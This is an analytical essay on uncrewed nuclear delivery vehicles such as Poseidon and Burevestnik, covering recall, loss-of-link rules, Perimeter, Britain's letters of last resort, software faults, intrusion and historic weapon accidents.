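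Even if the owner receives a reply from the weapon, the opponent may not believe it. The owner could have forged the message, and the opponent can't check the codes without learning secrets the owner will want to keep. The owner could share the weapon's last known position, but that might be days out of date, and sharing it would help the opponent find a secret weapon. If the weapon then exploded, the opponent would have to judge, probably in a hurry, whether the owner had lied or had tried to stop it and failed.

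### What a recalled vehicle would do

A recalled bomber can land, but it is not obvious what a one-way vehicle with a running reactor should do. Russia has not said whether Poseidon or Burevestnik can be recalled, so the options can only be inferred from physics and from proposals for other weapons. Broadly, the vehicle could return, hold its position, sink or crash, or disable its warhead and stay where it is.

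Poseidon would be better suited to returning than Burevestnik. Its nuclear reactor should give it enough energy to travel back to friendly waters, but someone would then have to recover an underwater vehicle of around 100 tonnes with a live warhead and a radioactive reactor. Its carrier submarine launches it from a tube, and there is no public evidence that the submarine can take it back. Burevestnik could fly home if its reactor and electronics lasted, but a cruise missile built for a single flight may have no way to land safely.

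Ordering the weapon to hold gives leaders more time to decide or negotiate, but the threat remains, and the weapon needs another order later, which can get lost as easily as the first. A Burevestnik would have to hold by circling, which would wear out the missile and add to the radioactivity it leaves in the air. A Poseidon could hold for much longer, but the opponent would have little reason to feel safer while the weapon waited.

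Sinking or crashing the vehicle would end the attack permanently if the warhead did not explode, but the reactor would remain dangerous. After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive material inside continues to produce heat, at first roughly 6% of the reactor's previous output and well under 1% a day later. Hecla and Kemp estimate that Burevestnik's reactor produces 4.3 megawatts, so the remaining heat would initially be about a quarter of a megawatt. Sea water could carry this heat away. If the missile came down on land, the core would lose the air that had cooled it in flight, and it might overheat and release more radioactive material.

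Disabling the warhead is the least disruptive choice, and Frankel judged it the cheapest and simplest way to stop a missile too. But he did not think it was enough, because the threatened country would still see a missile approaching and might retaliate before it landed. The weapon therefore has to become visibly harmless to the other side.

Frankel suggested a sequence that might achieve this for cruise missiles. On receiving the order, the missile would disarm its warhead, turn towards an uninhabited area such as an ocean, climb to where radar could detect it more easily and switch on a beacon. Alternatively, it could crash or blow itself up with conventional explosive. Burevestnik could in principle do any of this, but blowing it up could scatter radioactive material from its reactor.

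The closest equivalent for Poseidon would be to disarm, surface far from the coast and transmit its position. The other side could then watch the vehicle, which would largely solve the confirmation problem. But the other side's navy could also reach the vehicle first and examine or take it, so Russia would have a strong motive not to include this function. A compromise would be to surface only near waters that Russia controls, but the other side might then wait days for any evidence that the attack had been called off.

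### The debate about destroying missiles after launch

The United States has repeatedly declined to adopt a remote stop for nuclear weapons, although the idea is old. Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile goes off course, but American operational missiles do not. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, describe this as a deliberate choice, made because hostile radio signals might disable the weapons. They cite Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, in which General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, warns that any recall or self-destruct device would let a knowledgeable agent "dud" the missile. His command refused to add one, fearing that the Soviets might find a way to destroy all its missiles in flight.

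American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the President gives an order, according to an article in War on the Rocks. They include coded locks on warheads, called permissive action links. Frankel named his proposed devices "destructive action links" by analogy, because they would stop a weapon already in flight.

Frankel pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed, in their 1971 Accidents Agreement, that a country whose weapon is involved in an accidental or unauthorized incident must make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" it without causing damage. But Frankel found no device that would let the United States do this remotely after launch, and no official study of one. Allen and Levin say the country still had no such device in 2024. The agreement would not clearly cover a vehicle that leaders had launched on purpose and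 then wanted to recall.

He answered fears of sabotage mostly by calculating the odds that an enemy could guess the destruct code. The code would be a random 32-bit number, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. The missile would accept only a few attempts, and an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have a chance of about 1 in 43 million. A loitering vehicle would give an enemy more opportunities. If it allowed 100 guesses in each of 90 listening periods, the chance would rise to about 1 in 480,000. A longer code would make the chance negligible again, but would take longer to send over a slow link.

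Espionage worried him more, because someone who stole the code would not need to guess it. He proposed changing the codes regularly and splitting them between several centres, so that a spy in one could not disarm the whole force. He admitted that no general principle could reduce the risk to zero, and quoted former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy's remark that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

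To make that assurance possible, Frankel added a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct device once leaders had made an irrevocable decision to attack. This seems reasonable for a ballistic missile that lands within half an hour. But if a Poseidon travels for two or three days, leaders who send the code at launch can't stop the attack during that time. They could send it later, but that would give the enemy longer to use a stolen destruct code.

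Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with the devices, mainly because they would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. Frankel also considered whether a leader who could abort an attack might "play chicken" by launching one as a threat. He thought this unrealistic given the record of the previous 40 years, but that record involved missiles that nobody could recall, so it is weak evidence of how leaders would use weapons they can send out and stop.

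Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that better encryption and satellite links have resolved the old security fears. They propose a secure one-way link through which the president could abort a strike by destroying a missile as it climbs, sending it into space or disarming its warhead. They acknowledge that their case depends on the electronics being free of tampering. Because the link would be one-way, the missile also could not send back confirmation that the abort had worked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative more cautiously asked the Biden administration to re-examine post-launch destruct devices as part of a wider review of nuclear safeguards.

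Power's objection is weaker for a vehicle that waits for a release order. American ballistic missiles have no radio link for an enemy to attack after launch, so a recall device would create a new weakness. A vehicle that needs a release order must already have a receiver, codes and software that acts on messages. Adding a recall creates a second kind of message that an enemy might forge, but it doesn't add a radio link to a weapon that had none. The objection applies fully to a vehicle that strikes at a preset time and otherwise needs no messages, although a recall matters most for this design.

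## What the weapon does when it hears nothing

A waiting vehicle will eventually check for orders and receive nothing. It then follows its loss-of-link rule, the instruction for this case. A submarine captain who loses contact can decide what to do at the time, but an uncrewed vehicle has only the rule its builders gave it before it left.

Silence can mean that the country is at peace and has nothing to send, that the receiver has broken, that an enemy is jamming the signal, or that the people who send the orders are dead. The owner can rule out the peaceful explanation by broadcasting a routine message at every listening time, much as Russia's Zevs station continuously sends a code for "normal". A missing message then shows that something has failed, but doesn't show which of the other causes is responsible.

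### Four rules for silence

If the vehicle loses its link, it could keep waiting, return, disable itself or strike. The first three are fail-safe rules, because the lost link does not lead to an attack, while striking is a fail-deadly rule.

| Rule when the link fails | Half of the always/never requirement it sacrifices | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | "Always", for as long as the link is down | A delay, which ends when the link returns |
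| Return | "Always", until the owner can send the vehicle out again | The weapon leaves, and the enemy doesn't have to find it |
| Disable itself | "Always", permanently for that weapon | The loss of the weapon, for the price of a jammer |
| Strike | "Never" | Nothing, and it may suffer a nuclear attack |

Waiting looks like the best of the fail-safe rules because it gives an enemy the least advantage. But it leaves a live warhead out of contact at sea or in the air, and no machine can wait forever. The builders therefore need another rule for what the vehicle does when the wait ends. For instance, it could wait for 30 days and then disable its warhead.

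A vehicle that has already accepted a release order may need a different rule for losing contact. If it stopped whenever it lost contact, an enemy could halt an attack by jamming, so a government would probably let it continue without contact, as a ballistic missile does. Jamming would then block only a recall. A design that strikes at a preset time unless recalled is fail-deadly from the start, because the strike goes ahead if contact is lost at any point after launch and not restored.

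The fail-deadly rule gives an enemy a strong reason not to interfere with the communications link. But a solar storm, a corroded connector or a mistake at the transmitter could still interrupt it, and any of these could start a nuclear war if the vehicle treats silence as proof that its government is gone.

### How much silence proves

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the command has been destroyed, once the vehicle has received nothing. Let D stand for a destroyed command and S for silence. Then

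P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(D) is the prior, the chance of a destroyed command before anyone takes the silence into account. The numbers below are invented.

In ordinary times, suppose the prior probability that the command has been destroyed is 1 in 10,000. If it has been destroyed, the vehicle receives nothing 90% of the time rather than always, because a surviving transmitter might still be working. If the command is intact, faults cause silence 1% of the time. Out of a million such listening periods, the command would be destroyed in 100, and 90 of those would be silent. It would be intact in the other 999,900, of which 9,999 would be silent. Only 90 of the 10,089 silences, or about 0.9%, would come from a destroyed command, so a vehicle that struck whenever it heard nothing would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

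Suppose that in a crisis the prior rises to 5%, and jamming and damage raise the chance of silence from other causes to 20%. The probability that the command is gone is then about 19%. That is far higher than before, but the leaders would still be alive in about four cases out of five. The probability rises because war was already more likely before the link failed, even though silence is weaker evidence in a crisis. Silence is then only 4.5 times more likely if the command has been destroyed than if it hasn't, compared with 90 times normally.

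Whether a longer silence is stronger evidence of a destroyed command depends on why messages are missed in ordinary times. If each miss had an independent cause, the probability that command had been destroyed would rise from 0.9% after the first missed message to about 99% after the third in a row. But a broken receiver stays broken, and if a permanent fault of this kind explains all the innocent silences, the probability is still 0.9% after a hundred missed messages. A rule such as "strike after ten days without contact" therefore gives much less protection than it appears to.

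### Adding a sign of explosions

The builders could require the vehicle to detect nuclear explosions as well as radio silence. Suppose its sensors report explosions 95% of the time when the command has been destroyed and 0.1% of the time when it has not, and that the sensors' errors are independent of the radio's.

| | Ordinary times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that the command is destroyed | 0.01% | 5% |
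| Chance after silence | 0.9% | 19% |
| Chance after silence and reported explosions | 90% | 99.6% |

This is a large improvement, and it explains why designers want more than one sign that the command has been destroyed. But in ordinary times about one in ten strikes would still be a mistake, because the command was so unlikely to have been destroyed in the first place.

The 99.6% figure assumes that the two signs are independent, but they might not be in a real war. A limited nuclear exchange could set off the sensors and knock out the radio links while leaving the leaders alive and perhaps negotiating. If the crisis includes a 5% chance of such an exchange, the exchange would silence the link 60% of the time, and the sensors would detect it as reliably as they would detect an attack on the command, then the probability that the command has been destroyed when both signs are present falls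 from 99.6% to about 60%. This keeps the overall 20% chance of silence from other causes unchanged. In the other 40% of cases, the vehicle would turn a limited war into a larger one, against the wishes of leaders who could not reach it.

The sensors on a vehicle near a foreign port are also thousands of kilometres from its own capital, and an explosion nearby might well come from its own side's weapons. Shock waves through the ground or the sea can travel much further than light or blast, but earthquakes produce them too, and the waves do not show whether a particular group of people has survived.

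### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the best-known system for retaliating after losing contact with a country's leaders. Many writers call it the Dead Hand. Its rockets carry radio transmitters over the country and send launch orders directly to the missiles below, even if an attack has destroyed the command posts in between.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful public account of Soviet launch procedures. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then wait for proof of the attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still decide not to respond.

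The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post permission to order a launch, but the post first had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. A launch order therefore required prior permission from someone at the top and physical signs of an attack, as well as silence.

Accounts disagree mainly over what the people in the reserve post did. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear-command specialist Blair (1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and said that American officials had corroborated key details. In his account, electronic devices registered the loss of contact and the explosions, then put together the launch order and its codes. A small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic. This leaves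 it unclear whether the team had any say in the launch.

Blair also describes a test on 13 November 1984, in which a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but not of how the system would have behaved after a real attack, because there were no nuclear explosions for the sensors to detect.

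Former Soviet insiders contradict one another. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, saying in 1992 that the system was in place. He said light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. This rules out an accident on an ordinary day, but it leaves the system on in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to lose contact for reasons other than a nuclear attack.

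Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in an interview for the same study that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized". According to Surikov in Hines and colleagues, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the trigger as if it existed.

A third insider, General Andrian Danilevich, doesn't settle the matter. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he says that the Soviet Union first worked on preventing unauthorized launches, the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and then turned to "the opposite question", how to guarantee that the weapons would be launched. He describes a command missile that would go up only after seismic readings showed a massive attack. When the interviewer remarks that in the American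 equivalent somebody had to push a button, he answers, "Yes, that's right", without making clear which country's system he means. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes him elsewhere as saying that the Soviets considered automatic triggers "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them.

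It seems more likely that people made the final decision. Podvig cites Soviet documents, which are better evidence than memories. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and warning the adversary that they had done so, but that the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated in that mode. The journalist David Hoffman, interviewed by Daily Kos (2009), also says that the Soviets planned full automation, found it too risky and put men in the bunker as a "human firewall". The accounts may also conflict partly because "automatic" can describe the rockets, which could relay an order without help after a person had decided to send it. Even so, Podvig says that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had.

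Perimeter's present state is even less certain. In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was spending lavishly to modernize it and keep it on alert. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes it as an automatic system that remains in service "as far as I know". Podvig thinks the basics of Russian command have probably not changed, though today's procedure may differ in some respects. No public source establishes who staffs the reserve post now or what conditions they would have to confirm.

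No public evidence links Perimeter to Poseidon either. The detailed accounts describe orders to land-based ballistic missiles, and most of the testimony is decades older than Poseidon. A link is conceivable, since a government with a surviving reserve post might want that post to command all its remaining weapons. But a rocket's radio signal would not reach a deeply submerged vehicle unless the vehicle had an antenna at or near the surface.

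Comparisons with the Dead Hand also tend to miss a difference in design. Perimeter detects the silence at home, in a command post with sensors and a crew, and then sends the missiles a positive order to launch, so the missiles don't have to interpret the silence themselves. A loitering vehicle that struck after losing contact would have to interpret it alone, far from the capital and with nobody to check. That would make it much more dangerous than Perimeter, even the automatic version that Korobushin described.

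### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain relies on people aboard its missile submarines to interpret silence. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, according to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026). The crew may open the letter only if they conclude that a nuclear attack has effectively destroyed Britain and that no orders are coming. Otherwise officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office.

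Naval Gazing lists four instructions the letter can contain: retaliate, hold fire, join a friendly government such as the United States or Australia, or use the captain's own judgement. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) quotes a different list, which an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner" gave the historian Peter Hennessy. That list separates serving under American command from sailing to Australia, and has no instruction simply to hold fire. Neither list has official confirmation. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence had no such information in its documents when it answered a freedom-of-information request.

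The procedure for deciding that Britain is gone is also partly secret. In 1983, the rule for the older Polaris submarines was to open a letter from the fleet's commander after an evident nuclear attack, or after four hours without British naval communications, according to *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki. On that account, silence alone was enough reason to open the letter. But opening it did not launch any missiles, and the crew could keep listening for communications after reading it.

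The most famous check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Hennessy describes it as one of the last tests, carried out over several days, though Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) describes the popular dead man's switch version as probably untrue. In mid-2026 the BBC shut down Radio 4's long-wave broadcast. If submarines did use this test, a broadcasting decision had produced one of their signs of national destruction. A crew would know about the closure, or could at least wonder whether the station had closed. An uncrewed vehicle that had left port that spring with the same test in its software would have treated the silence as evidence of an attack.

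The letters, like a loitering weapon's instructions, can become outdated. Tony Blair was annoyed to learn that a submarine that had sailed shortly before he took office in 1997 would carry his predecessor's letter throughout its patrol. A vehicle that waits for months would have the same problem for longer.

Human crews can also make mistakes. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* questions whether an isolated submarine crew could judge who had survived in Britain, and asks how the captain would know whom to strike. These serious objections apply even more strongly to software, which could not notice that the attack came from an unexpected country unless its builders had planned for that.

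The crew can also decline to fire. Arms Control Wonk reports that senior naval figures have suggested a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate. This makes British retaliation less certain, which a strict believer in deterrence would count as a flaw. But it also means that someone would ask, after the destruction of Britain, whether killing millions more people still had a purpose. Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) reports that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have decided against retaliating.

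### The argument over fail-deadly rules

If the weapons can fire only on an order from the capital, destroying the capital and the leadership in it might prevent retaliation, and an enemy confident that it would has a reason to strike first. The argument for a fail-deadly rule is that it removes this reason, because losing the capital would itself trigger retaliation.

The rule might also calm the government that owns the weapons. Korobushin said that Soviet radar would confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, and that the leaders might need more than ten of those minutes to decide. Leaders who expect to lose their only chance to retaliate have a strong motive to launch on a warning that could be false, and Danilevich mentions flocks of geese as one cause of such warnings. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reports that two Soviet sources told Wired that Perimeter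 was meant to relieve this pressure and "cool down all these hotheads". One was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* reports that he praised the system for removing "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military.

This is a good argument for making sure that retaliation can happen without the leaders, but a much weaker one for making it automatic. A staffed reserve post, a crewed submarine or an officer with predelegated authority can also retaliate after the capital is destroyed. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of the weapons, and Soviet planners did not expect that to happen. Podvig cites a document which suggests that they expected only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

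A fail-deadly rule can also deter only people who know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War, which Hoffman calls a dangerous mistake. It accepted whatever risk of accidental launch the system carried, but the American leaders whom the system might have deterred did not know it existed. But a government that announced the rule would have trouble reversing it without looking weak.

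An enemy might set off the weapon even if they believed the threat. In a conventional war, attackers often bomb headquarters and radio stations. Against a country with fail-deadly weapons, they would have to protect that country's transmitters and hope that the transmitters did not break down by themselves.

In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn took this logic to its extreme by imagining a computer that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States, and that nobody could stop. In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an excerpt from his book, Kahn (2014) was attacking the common view of nuclear war as instant and automatic, not proposing to build the device. A single Poseidon would be far less destructive, but under a fail-deadly rule it would share the machine's main defect. If deterrence failed, or the link merely broke, it would attack whether or not anyone alive still wanted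 it to.

The case against the rule seems clearly stronger for a loitering vehicle. Its link is poor even in peacetime, so harmless silences would be common. At the 1% failure rate used above, ten vehicles that each listened once a day would together miss a message about once every ten days. Russia also has crewed submarines and mobile missiles that could retaliate. A vehicle that waited for a positive order would therefore add to Russia's deterrent without having to interpret silence, even if some genuine orders never reached it.

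## Errors, intrusion and loss with nobody on board

A vehicle that strikes only on a fresh order can still be dangerous if its equipment fails, an intruder gets into its software, or someone else finds it. The crew of a submarine or bomber deals with such problems as they come up, but on an uncrewed vehicle the software has to do this, and any problem it can't handle has to wait until somebody reaches the vehicle.

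### What the software has to get right

The vehicle in the earlier example has to keep track of its position while it waits 500 kilometres from an enemy port. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, because the signals fade within centimetres. A submerged vehicle can instead use inertial navigation, which measures its accelerations and turns and adds them up from a known starting point. Small measurement errors accumulate over time. At an invented drift of one kilometre a day, the vehicle would be about 30 kilometres out after a month. An error that size hardly matters in the open ocean, but near a coast it could put the vehicle aground or in a neutral country's waters. The vehicle could correct its position by comparing the seabed with a stored chart, or by raising an antenna for a satellite fix and risking detection.

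Poseidon also has to avoid obstacles and pursuers. Hruby and Miller thought it unclear whether it follows a fixed route or can detect and avoid obstacles. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Putin said in 2018 that it would rely on speed, depth, manoeuvrability and quietness to reach its target. His description suggests that it can turn sharply, but not that it can react to what it meets. Sonar that sends out sound gives away the vehicle's position, but sonar that only listens won't detect an undersea mountain. Software that confused a trawler with a warship might flee from the trawler or ignore the warship.

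Poseidon may not need to recognise a fixed target such as a port. Hruby and Miller infer from its reported large yield that its builders did not intend it to be precise, so Russia would probably set the detonation point before launch. A navigation error could then make it detonate in the wrong place. Aircraft carrier groups, which Putin also named as targets, are harder to attack because they can move hundreds of kilometres in a day. Somebody would have to send the vehicle their new position, or it would have to find and identify the ships itself.

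Burevestnik's reactor needs constant control. In the model by Hecla and Kemp, it produces about 4.3 megawatts at cruise, but the missile needs more than 15 while climbing or manoeuvring near its target, some of which ordinary fuel might supply. The largest demand could therefore come at the end of a long flight, when the reactor is in its worst condition. Hecla told NPR that hot compressed air is "very good at eroding engine components". Hruby and Miller cite nuclear power plants as an example of rule-based software already doing this kind of control work, although those plants also have operators on site.

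A person or a machine also has to monitor the warhead. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describes a monitor that shows a bomber's crew whether the weapon is armed or safe. An uncrewed vehicle can carry the same sensors, but either its software has to act on the reading or the vehicle has to transmit it, which might reveal its position.

The software has to check whether a message is genuine and still valid. If orders expire after a few hours, checking their validity requires an accurate clock. If a power fault set the clock back, the vehicle could accept an expired order.

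A failure in any of these tasks might only end the mission, or it could lead to a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered or that happens in the wrong place.

| Task | A fault that ends the mission | A fault that could cause wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding its position | The vehicle runs aground | It obeys a real order but strikes the wrong place |
| Avoiding obstacles and pursuers | It collides with something | Under a sensor rule, it treats a pursuit as an attack |
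| Recognising a target, if it has to | It finds nothing and does not strike | It strikes the wrong ship |
| Running the reactor and watching the warhead | The reactor shuts down | The warhead arms without an order |
| Checking messages | It rejects a real release order | It accepts a false or expired release order, or rejects a real recall |

### What was unreliable in 2021

Hruby and Miller published an assessment of this technology in August 2021. Hruby had previously run Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They wrote that algorithms still had trouble identifying objects reliably, responding in real time, planning and controlling a route without GPS, and defending against cyberattacks. Most military and commercial systems of the time therefore still relied on people to control them remotely or assist them. Developers were also building autonomous systems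 before anyone had settled how to test them or make them fail safely.

Their findings are now five years old. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote, has improved a great deal since, so the conclusion about identifying objects is probably the most outdated. The findings on submerged navigation are less affected, because better software cannot get satellite signals through sea water.

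More recent evidence is less specific. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, still describes AI tools as unreliable. They can make up plausible information, produce results their users did not want, and be compromised by attackers. But the paper's example of made-up information is a legal brief that cites nonexistent precedents, which is weak evidence of whether a vehicle can hold its position or recognise a ship.

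No public source establishes that Poseidon or Burevestnik uses machine learning. Hruby and Miller describe the degree of autonomy that Russia intends for them as "unclear and undisclosed", and consider Poseidon probably only semi-autonomous. They cite Horowitz and colleagues, who think nuclear systems will probably use rule-based software because the consequences of failure would be so severe. Sutton also expects simple programming. All of them are reasoning from what a sensible designer would do rather than from anything Russia has disclosed.

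Rule-based software fails when it meets a condition its rules don't cover. Machine learning can handle more conditions, but it can fail badly in situations unlike its training data, and its builders may be unable to explain why. Hruby and Miller point out that Poseidon's reactor could supply enough power for heavy computing, but the builders would still need sensors and training data. Almost no real data exist from long nuclear patrols without a crew, so the builders would have to simulate much of the training data, and the simulations would include only conditions that somebody had anticipated.

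### Why a longer patrol is riskier

Even very reliable equipment becomes likely to fail if it runs for long enough. Suppose that a fault has a constant rate r per hour. Divide a patrol of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of no fault in one interval is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of no fault in any of them is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt). Therefore

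chance of at least one fault in t hours = 1 − e^(−rt)

As an invented example, suppose that faults that end the mission occur once every 1,000 hours on average, and faults that could cause wrongful use occur once every 10 million hours.

| Time under way | Chance of a fault that ends the mission | Chance of a fault that could cause wrongful use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (a ballistic missile's flight) | 0.05% | 1 in 20 million |
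| 77 hours (Poseidon covering 10,000 km at 70 knots) | 7% | 1 in 130,000 |
| 30 days | 51% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 180 days | 99% | 1 in 2,300 |

With the same equipment, a fault that could cause wrongful use is more than 8,000 times as likely over 180 days as over half an hour. At these rates the risk from one patrol still seems fairly low, but if a government kept ten such vehicles out continuously for ten years, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 8%. That seems far too high for a fault that could destroy a city.

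The separate columns slightly overstate the danger from one vehicle, because a vehicle that has already broken down may be unable to do anything worse. If every fault that ended the mission also made the warhead safe, the chance of wrongful use over 180 days would fall from 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 10,000. That reduction depends on the builders making sure that a breakdown disables the warhead. Otherwise, a vehicle could lose its engine and still carry a live warhead.

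The owner can measure only one of these rates by testing. After T hours of testing without a fault, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. Showing that the mission-ending rate is below 1 per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 fault-free hours, or about four months with one vehicle. Showing that the other rate is below 1 per 10 million hours would take 30 million fault-free hours, or about 3,400 years with one vehicle and 34 years with a hundred. For that rate, the owner has to rely on analysing the design, and the analysis can miss the same things the designers missed.

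A few years at sea without an incident would prove very little about the risk of wrongful use, but they might well persuade people that the risk is low. Horowitz and colleagues warn of similar misplaced trust in computer systems that advise leaders in a crisis, and compare it with fatal crashes in which drivers had come to trust Tesla's Autopilot too much.

Assuming a constant failure rate is also a simplification. Worn parts fail more often, and radiation would gradually damage Burevestnik's electronics, so its failure rate would probably rise during a flight. Software errors don't occur at random. The same error could affect every vehicle in the fleet on the same day, for instance when a date or message takes a form that the builders never tested. A crew can repair a pump or switch off a malfunctioning computer, though crews can't prevent every failure and also make errors.

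### Intrusion

A crew also guards against intrusion. If someone tampers with the software on a crewed submarine or bomber, the people aboard can notice the odd behaviour, disconnect the affected equipment and continue manually. Horowitz and colleagues argue that an adversary could take control of a vehicle with nobody aboard to do this.

Horowitz and colleagues point out that cutting the vehicle off from all outside messages would close only some of the routes into the system, because someone could still tamper with the vehicle while it was ashore for maintenance. Cutting it off would also leave the owner unable to recall the weapon.

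An owner who cut a vehicle's communication links for fear of a false order would also lose the ability to send it a release order, and would have to rely on a preset time or a sensor rule instead. Keeping a link and accepting some risk of intrusion looks like the better choice for any vehicle that leaves its base before leaders have decided to strike.

The harm from an intrusion depends on what the intruder reaches. A false recall would deprive the owner of a weapon. False navigation data could send the vehicle off course, and a nuclear weapon off the wrong coast could cause a crisis without exploding. A false release order would be the worst case. Horowitz and colleagues raise the possibility of "catalytic escalation", in which a third party takes over one state's weapon and uses it to attack another, so that the two go to war. They consider this less likely, and it seems to require much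 more than steering the vehicle. If the warhead has its own coded lock, separate from the navigation computer, an intruder who controlled the course would still not control whether the warhead exploded. Nobody outside Russia can say publicly whether Poseidon or Burevestnik has that separation.

Removing the crew eliminates the risk that they will mutiny or panic and use the weapons without an order. Some B-52 crews of the 1960s could physically have armed and dropped their bombs without one. The people who build, load and maintain an uncrewed vehicle could still tamper with it, however, and the tampering might go unnoticed for the whole patrol.

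The US Air Force warned in its 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, quoted by Horowitz and colleagues, that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and might not be considered even then.

### The drone lost in Iran

Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 in December 2011 is the best-known case of a state losing a secret uncrewed aircraft largely intact. The drone was on a CIA mission when it came down, and Iran then showed a nearly undamaged aircraft on television.

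Iran and the United States disagreed about why the drone was lost. Iran said it had brought the drone down by electronic warfare about 140 miles inside its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011). American officials told Good Morning America that the operators had lost control because of a malfunction and that the drone had glided into Iranian airspace. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no indication of hostile activity.

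An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* said that the drone should have returned to base automatically when it lost its data link. Because it didn't, he thought a software or mechanical failure was likely. That is reasonable, but Iranian interference could also explain why it didn't return, so the cause remains in dispute. With a nuclear weapon, this uncertainty would itself be a serious problem, because the owner would need to know quickly whether one system had broken down or an enemy could interfere with the rest of the fleet.

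The drone's loss is good evidence of what could happen if a state lost custody of a nuclear-armed system. President Obama asked Iran to return the drone, but his defence secretary said he did not expect Iran to do so. American officials doubted that Iran could copy the stealth design, but they feared that it might recover the flight path and learn what the CIA had been watching, or pass the aircraft to China. Whoever captured a loitering weapon could similarly learn where it had waited and what it was meant to hit, and would also have a nuclear warhead. A government that had never admitted deploying the weapon might hesitate to ask for it back.

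The case is much less informative about wrongful use, because the RQ-170 was a surveillance drone. It also came down on land, inside the country it was spying on, whereas a Poseidon that failed in deep water might be out of everyone's reach.

The United States has lost nuclear weapons at sea as well. In 1958 the crew of a damaged B-47 dropped a bomb, without its nuclear capsule, into the water near Savannah, Georgia. Searchers covered three square miles and never found it, according to Reese. In 1965 an attack aircraft with a nuclear weapon rolled off an aircraft carrier more than 500 miles from land, and the Navy lost the pilot, the aircraft and the weapon. In both cases witnesses could report the loss straight away. The owner of a silent uncrewed vehicle might not learn of its loss for weeks, and might then have to search thousands of kilometres of ocean.

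### Palomares and Thule

The bomber accidents are the strongest evidence that a nuclear weapon can go through a disaster without a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling aircraft near Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the eleven people on the two aircraft. The conventional explosive in two of the weapons went off when they hit the ground, which scattered radioactive material. Searchers found the third weapon on land and the fourth in the sea after almost three months. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

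In January 1968 another B-52, also with four weapons, crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway at Thule in Greenland. Six of the seven crew survived. Fire destroyed all four weapons, and workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The Strategic Air Command ended its airborne alert that year. The reasons Reese gives include these accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could take over some of the bombers' work.

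None of the eight weapons produced a nuclear explosion, and Reese reports that the United States has never had an accidental one, "even a partial one". This is partly because the explosive around the nuclear material has to go off at many points at almost the same instant to compress it evenly. A fire or crash normally sets it off at a single point, which blows the weapon apart without a nuclear explosion. Designers later added switches that close only on a special signal, and placed them beside parts that fail early in a fire or crash, so that an accident disables the weapon before it can bypass the switches.

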